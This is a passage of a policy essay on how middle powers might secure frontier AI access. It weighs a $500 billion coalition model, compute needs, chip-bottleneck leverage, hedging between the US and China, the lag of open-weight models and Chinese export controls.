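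Leicht doubts that any of this will happen, because finance ministries would have to take a vast risk on a technology they still consider speculative while the United States tried to persuade members to leave. He also rejects the idea of a cheaper company that stays a few months behind the best models. He argues that second-best models would not solve the problem if Washington withheld the best ones, and that importing would be cheaper if it didn't.

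### Does it need 3 million chips?

Figures from Anthropic allow a partial check. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, an Anthropic researcher has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. A reply to that post points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

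Suppose each of Leicht's chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of a Blackwell chip's peak. Three million chips would then perform 3 × 10²¹ operations a second. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about nine hours, and one ten times larger in less than four days.

Final training runs therefore cannot justify Leicht's estimate, but he wants most of the compute for experiments, repeated training, and AI agents that write the project's code. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figures do weaken one step in Leicht's reasoning, however. He sets the project's needs at roughly the planned build-out of one American developer, assuming that lower customer demand would offset the need for more research. If the best models need fewer operations than outsiders thought, better methods must explain more of the American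 lead, and a coalition cannot acquire those methods by buying Nvidia chips.

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold each year. This helps a country that wants a reliable model for a fixed job, as in Verdi's plan. It helps much less with reaching the frontier, because the leading developers use the same improvements to move further ahead.

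### Using bottlenecks as a threat

Leicht's project would need American chips to build a rival to American models, so he proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would restrict exports of lithography machines and raw materials, and of memory if South Korea joined. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby the US government to let it keep selling.

Brookings rejects this. It wants members to make their mutual dependence with the United States more visible, but not to use chip inputs to pressure it, because that would invite the confrontation the coalition is trying to avoid. The disagreement arises partly because the proposed coalitions have different aims. A coalition making railway software can hope that Washington will tolerate it, but one building a frontier model probably cannot.

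The threatened ban on new lithography machines would also work slowly. Chip factories could keep running the machines they already own, so the ban would mostly limit future production, while an American ban on chip exports would stop the project's growth at once. Withholding memory would hurt Nvidia much faster, but Leicht thinks South Korea is unlikely to join reliably, so the coalition he considers most likely would lack that option.

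guywj proposes using the bottlenecks for a cheaper purpose first. Middle powers would combine Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chip equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise, and bargain for access to American frontier models. If this succeeded, they would save $500 billion. If it failed because members broke ranks, they would have learned that the larger project would probably fail too. If it worked only for a time, they could reuse the coalition to build their own model.

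This is a better first step than immediately committing $500 billion, but Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the price, as chips grew scarcer and American developers moved further ahead. An unsuccessful threat might also encourage the United States to find other suppliers. The pooled version would have to improve considerably on the national one, as guywj's own account of ASML shows.

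### Would the coalition hold?

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, rejected the wider idea of middle-power cooperation in July 2026. In posts quoted by Hioe (2026), he wrote that middle powers "don't have a coherent basis for alignment" and that their efforts would waste time, money and political capital. He added that there was "no credible free world alternative to American tech".

The Strategist's *A critique of middle power strategy shows why we need it* replies that these countries are democracies with similar levels of development and often share security interests. It argues that they want to protect themselves in case American support weakens, without replacing the United States. This answers Colby fairly well for Japan, Australia and much of Europe, but the description does not fit the Gulf monarchies, and India's close relations with Russia divide it from Europe.

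Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, shares some of Colby's doubts about a broad bloc. He thinks it would lack the anti-colonial beliefs that helped hold the Non-Aligned Movement together during the Cold War, but he still expects narrower partnerships on particular technologies. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* finds that technology agreements among middle powers are increasing rapidly, though such agreements are harder to keep under American pressure than to sign.

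That pressure may already be starting. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August 2026. The draft said that countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

Colby's objection is therefore stronger against a coalition of all middle powers than against the small group that Brookings proposes. But Brookings builds its group around Japan and South Korea, which Leicht expects to put their security ties with Washington first. They would have to do less under its plan than under his, since they could stay in Pax Silica and keep buying American chips. They would still have to commit public money to one another's suppliers, and Brookings concedes that both have unresolved concerns about trust and technology transfer.

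## Dealing with both the United States and China

A government can reduce its exposure to the United States by hedging, without waiting for Japan and South Korea to join a coalition. Hedging covers three different practices, and a country can adopt one without the others.

### Three practices called hedging

| Practice | Danger it addresses | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from several suppliers | One company raises prices or withdraws a model | Staff and contracts that keep systems interchangeable | All the suppliers obey the same government |
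| Keeping an open-weight model as a fallback | A company or government cuts off access | Engineers and hardware that may stand idle, and a weaker model | The model ages and nobody publishes a better one |
| Courting both governments | One superpower uses access to extract concessions | Suspicion, and perhaps exclusion from one side's programmes | Either superpower insists on a choice |

The June 2026 order affected only one company. If it had covered every American frontier model, a foreign ministry or hospital would have needed a model on its own servers or a supplier from another country.

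Chatham House's hedging path combines the first and third practices. A country might use American cloud services, European privacy tools and Chinese hardware alongside its own models for particular jobs. Chatham House advises governments to buy only systems that work with other vendors' products, and to build real independence only where it is essential, as in defence. They should also set aside money and negotiate alternative partnerships in advance. A ministry that waits for a cut-off before looking for alternatives will be competing with every other customer that has just lost access.

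A country can also lose its ability to switch suppliers without deciding to, as its data formats, software connections and staff training gradually adapt to one of them. Chatham House therefore recommends hedging only to countries with deep technical expertise, enough money to coordinate several systems, and no immediate threat to their existence. The last condition makes sense for seeking good relations with both governments, because a country that relies on American troops can't easily risk annoying Washington. It makes less sense for keeping a fallback model, which a threatened country may need more than a secure country does.

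### The UAE and Singapore

The UAE accepted limits on its work with China in return for American chips. Chatham House sees this as alignment from a position of strength, because the Emiratis had capital, energy and a useful location to bargain with. The UAE became the first international partner in the Stargate data-centre project.

Singapore, one of Chatham House's examples of a hedger, works with both sides. Its national AI programme has built versions of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, on open-weight models from both Google and Alibaba.

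American companies wanted large sites with plentiful power. Singapore lacks the land and energy for a campus like the one planned in Abu Dhabi, but it has the engineers and administrators to run a mixed system. The UAE gets far more compute from its deal, though it would find it harder to return to Chinese suppliers if Washington changed the terms. It can still fall back on its own open-weight models.

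### The case for open models

The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) summarises a paper led by Guy Ward-Jackson. He calls national frontier models a distraction for most governments, because such models would probably fall behind the leading ones within months. Leicht agrees, but wants governments to import the best models, while Ward-Jackson wants them to adapt open ones.

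The institute asks governments to fund flagship open-source AI programmes, strategic datasets and shared benchmarks. It also wants them to treat open-source tools as critical national infrastructure and use public procurement to support open standards. It estimates that open-source code underpins 96% of American civil and military codebases.

Its main example is Ukraine. In the paper's foreword, Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, writes that the country built and sustained its digital state in wartime with open-source software, open data and open standards. This is good evidence about software, but it only partly applies to AI models. If the developers of an open-source program abandon it, Ukrainian engineers can maintain it themselves. They could also keep running and adapting an abandoned model, but training a successor near the frontier would take far more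 compute than Ukraine has.

Bornyakov also values openness because it lets a government see inside the systems it uses for defence and health care. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A government can test and modify such a model, but it cannot fully check what went into it.

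The institute warns that open models can create a new kind of lock-in. The United States and China both promote them to spread their own technology, and a country that downloads a model for free may still become dependent on that model family and the tools and standards around it. The institute wants middle powers to contribute to shared tools, data and benchmarks so that no single country or company sets the rules. This would help with standards, but they would still rely on someone else to train the next large model.

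### How far open models trail

Leicht expects this reliance to end badly. He argues that American developers find it hard to meet revenue targets while giving away impressive models, and that China may stop publishing its models once other countries depend on them.

How far open models trail the frontier depends on the measure used. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score on a general index to when the weights of an open model with the same score were published. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was 130 days behind at its release.

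By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. If developers stopped publishing weights altogether, every fallback's lag would grow by a day each day.

Refusing Chinese models widens the gap. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date, so a government that insisted on an American fallback would be almost three months further behind.

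Other measurements put open models further behind. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so public test scores may overstate open models' abilities.

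Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than about eight hours, and that open models can do longer tasks about four months after closed ones. That delay matters most in cyber defence, where Leicht's case for frontier models is strongest, and less for ordinary office work, such as that of a tax office.

A government that turned to open models would still need hardware to run them. The most capable ones can require millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*. The government would have to buy or reserve that hardware before any American cut-off, since an order that stopped access to models might also stop chip exports. Webster adds that Chinese models have some political constraints built into their weights, so a ministry would need to test how they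 answer questions about China.

### Will China keep publishing them?

The evidence from late 2026 on whether Chinese companies will keep publishing their models' weights is mixed. Alibaba, whose earlier open Qwen models spread around the world, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November without publishing the weights. Less than two weeks earlier, Moonshot had published the weights for Kimi. Two companies' choices do not establish a trend, but Alibaba's shows that a government that has adopted an open model family cannot count on the next version being open.

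Beijing may also decide for Chinese companies whether to offer their models overseas. China's commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered open models as well as closed ones, though the limits might apply only to future releases.

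On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft list of new export controls. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that it would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26 others. Of these, 23 relate to AI and include large language models, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Days later, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. The account added that the controls would not cover foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or software connections.

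The draft restricts the more dependable option for a country that wants a fallback. It puts controls on copies that run on foreign servers, which nobody in China can switch off, but not on online services, which the Chinese company can shut down at any time.

The draft is not a ban, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights after it appeared. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster doubts that fear of domestic dissent would lead to a crackdown, because the authorities already monitor the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a model that could be used for cyberattacks on China might lead to one. A middle-power government can protect itself somewhat by downloading and testing the best open models as they appear, since later export controls would not disable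 the copies it already holds.

### Joining both sides

Courting both governments now involves two rival organisations, the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China launched WAICO in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. It had 38 members a month later, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

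China presents WAICO as help for countries that the AI economy has left out. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) reports that Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, and centres for AI applications with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. These offers could be useful to Indonesia but would do little for Japan or Germany, which are short of frontier models and compute rather than training.

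Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both organisations, and its decision alarmed Washington. The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, a Reuters report from August 2026, quotes the draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives": "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter is addressed to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June.

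The letter was an undated draft that is not known to have been sent. Pax Silica is non-binding, so a country that ignored the letter would risk American displeasure and exclusion from the initiative, but not a legal penalty. Brookings worries more about the wording. The draft never names China, so Washington could apply it to a joint project between Europe, Japan and South Korea that did not involve China.

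If Washington did send the letter in this form, it would restrict only one of the three kinds of hedging, because the text concerns membership of organisations. Governments could still buy from several companies or run Kimi on their own servers. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026, when a big American developer was returning to open weights, and decided against it. Washington could still tighten its position. In October the Chinese commerce ministry objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Sanctions can make it risky to pay a company for support even where its model is free to download.

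### How Washington sees Chinese offers

Not all American analysts want partners to give up Chinese technology. In *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, a CNAS report, Chilukuri and Scanlon (2025) examine China's ten-year effort to build digital infrastructure abroad, with case studies of Indonesia, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. They see dangers, including espionage, Chinese leverage over buyers and the spread of surveillance technology. But they also think that much of what China sells is harmless, and that trying to stop Chinese technology everywhere is "doomed to fail".

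They want Washington to concentrate on a few important countries and six kinds of technology, including AI, data centres and cloud services. State support lets Chinese companies undercut their rivals, and in 5G telecoms the West had no supplier that could match Huawei's subsidised prices. The United States is much better placed in AI, because its companies hold 70% of the global cloud market.

Chilukuri and Scanlon propose partnerships in which a country that meets conditions, such as removing Chinese-linked digital infrastructure, gets faster approvals and more support from Washington. This would go further than the draft letter because it would affect what a country buys as well as what it joins. They also admit that Washington has weakened its own case, since it cannot easily ask developing countries to limit Beijing's leverage while using tariffs and export controls as leverage itself.

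### Threatening to turn to China

A bolder form of hedging would be to threaten to side with China. The United States needs chips, equipment and diplomatic support from its allies to stay ahead of China. If it denied them its best AI and China offered them access, they would have much less reason to keep providing that help. On this argument, middle powers should help the United States, ask for continued access in return, and be visibly ready to change sides if they can't get the AI their security requires. The threat is meant to let them remain in the American camp on acceptable terms.

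A threat to switch to China works only if China is a plausible alternative, and for now it can offer models more easily than compute. Webster notes that Chinese developers' limited access to chips makes it hard for them to serve their users while training new models. A country that switched could download Chinese weights, but it would probably still run them on American chips. China is also not clearly a more dependable supplier than the United States. It is considering export controls of its own, and it has already used its hold over critical minerals to retaliate against American tariffs.

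Leicht thinks the United States should remain the preferred partner even if China develops a competitive export programme, though he asserts this more than he argues for it. He concedes that some middle powers will do well by playing the two off against each other.

The countries that could most credibly threaten to turn to China are unlikely to be the ones that control the strongest bottlenecks. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have the most to withhold from American AI companies, but they rely on the United States for their defence, so Washington has little reason to believe they would do so. Brazil or Indonesia could turn to China more easily, but American developers need less from them. Kazakhstan is unusual because it is free to turn to China and has minerals that chipmakers want.
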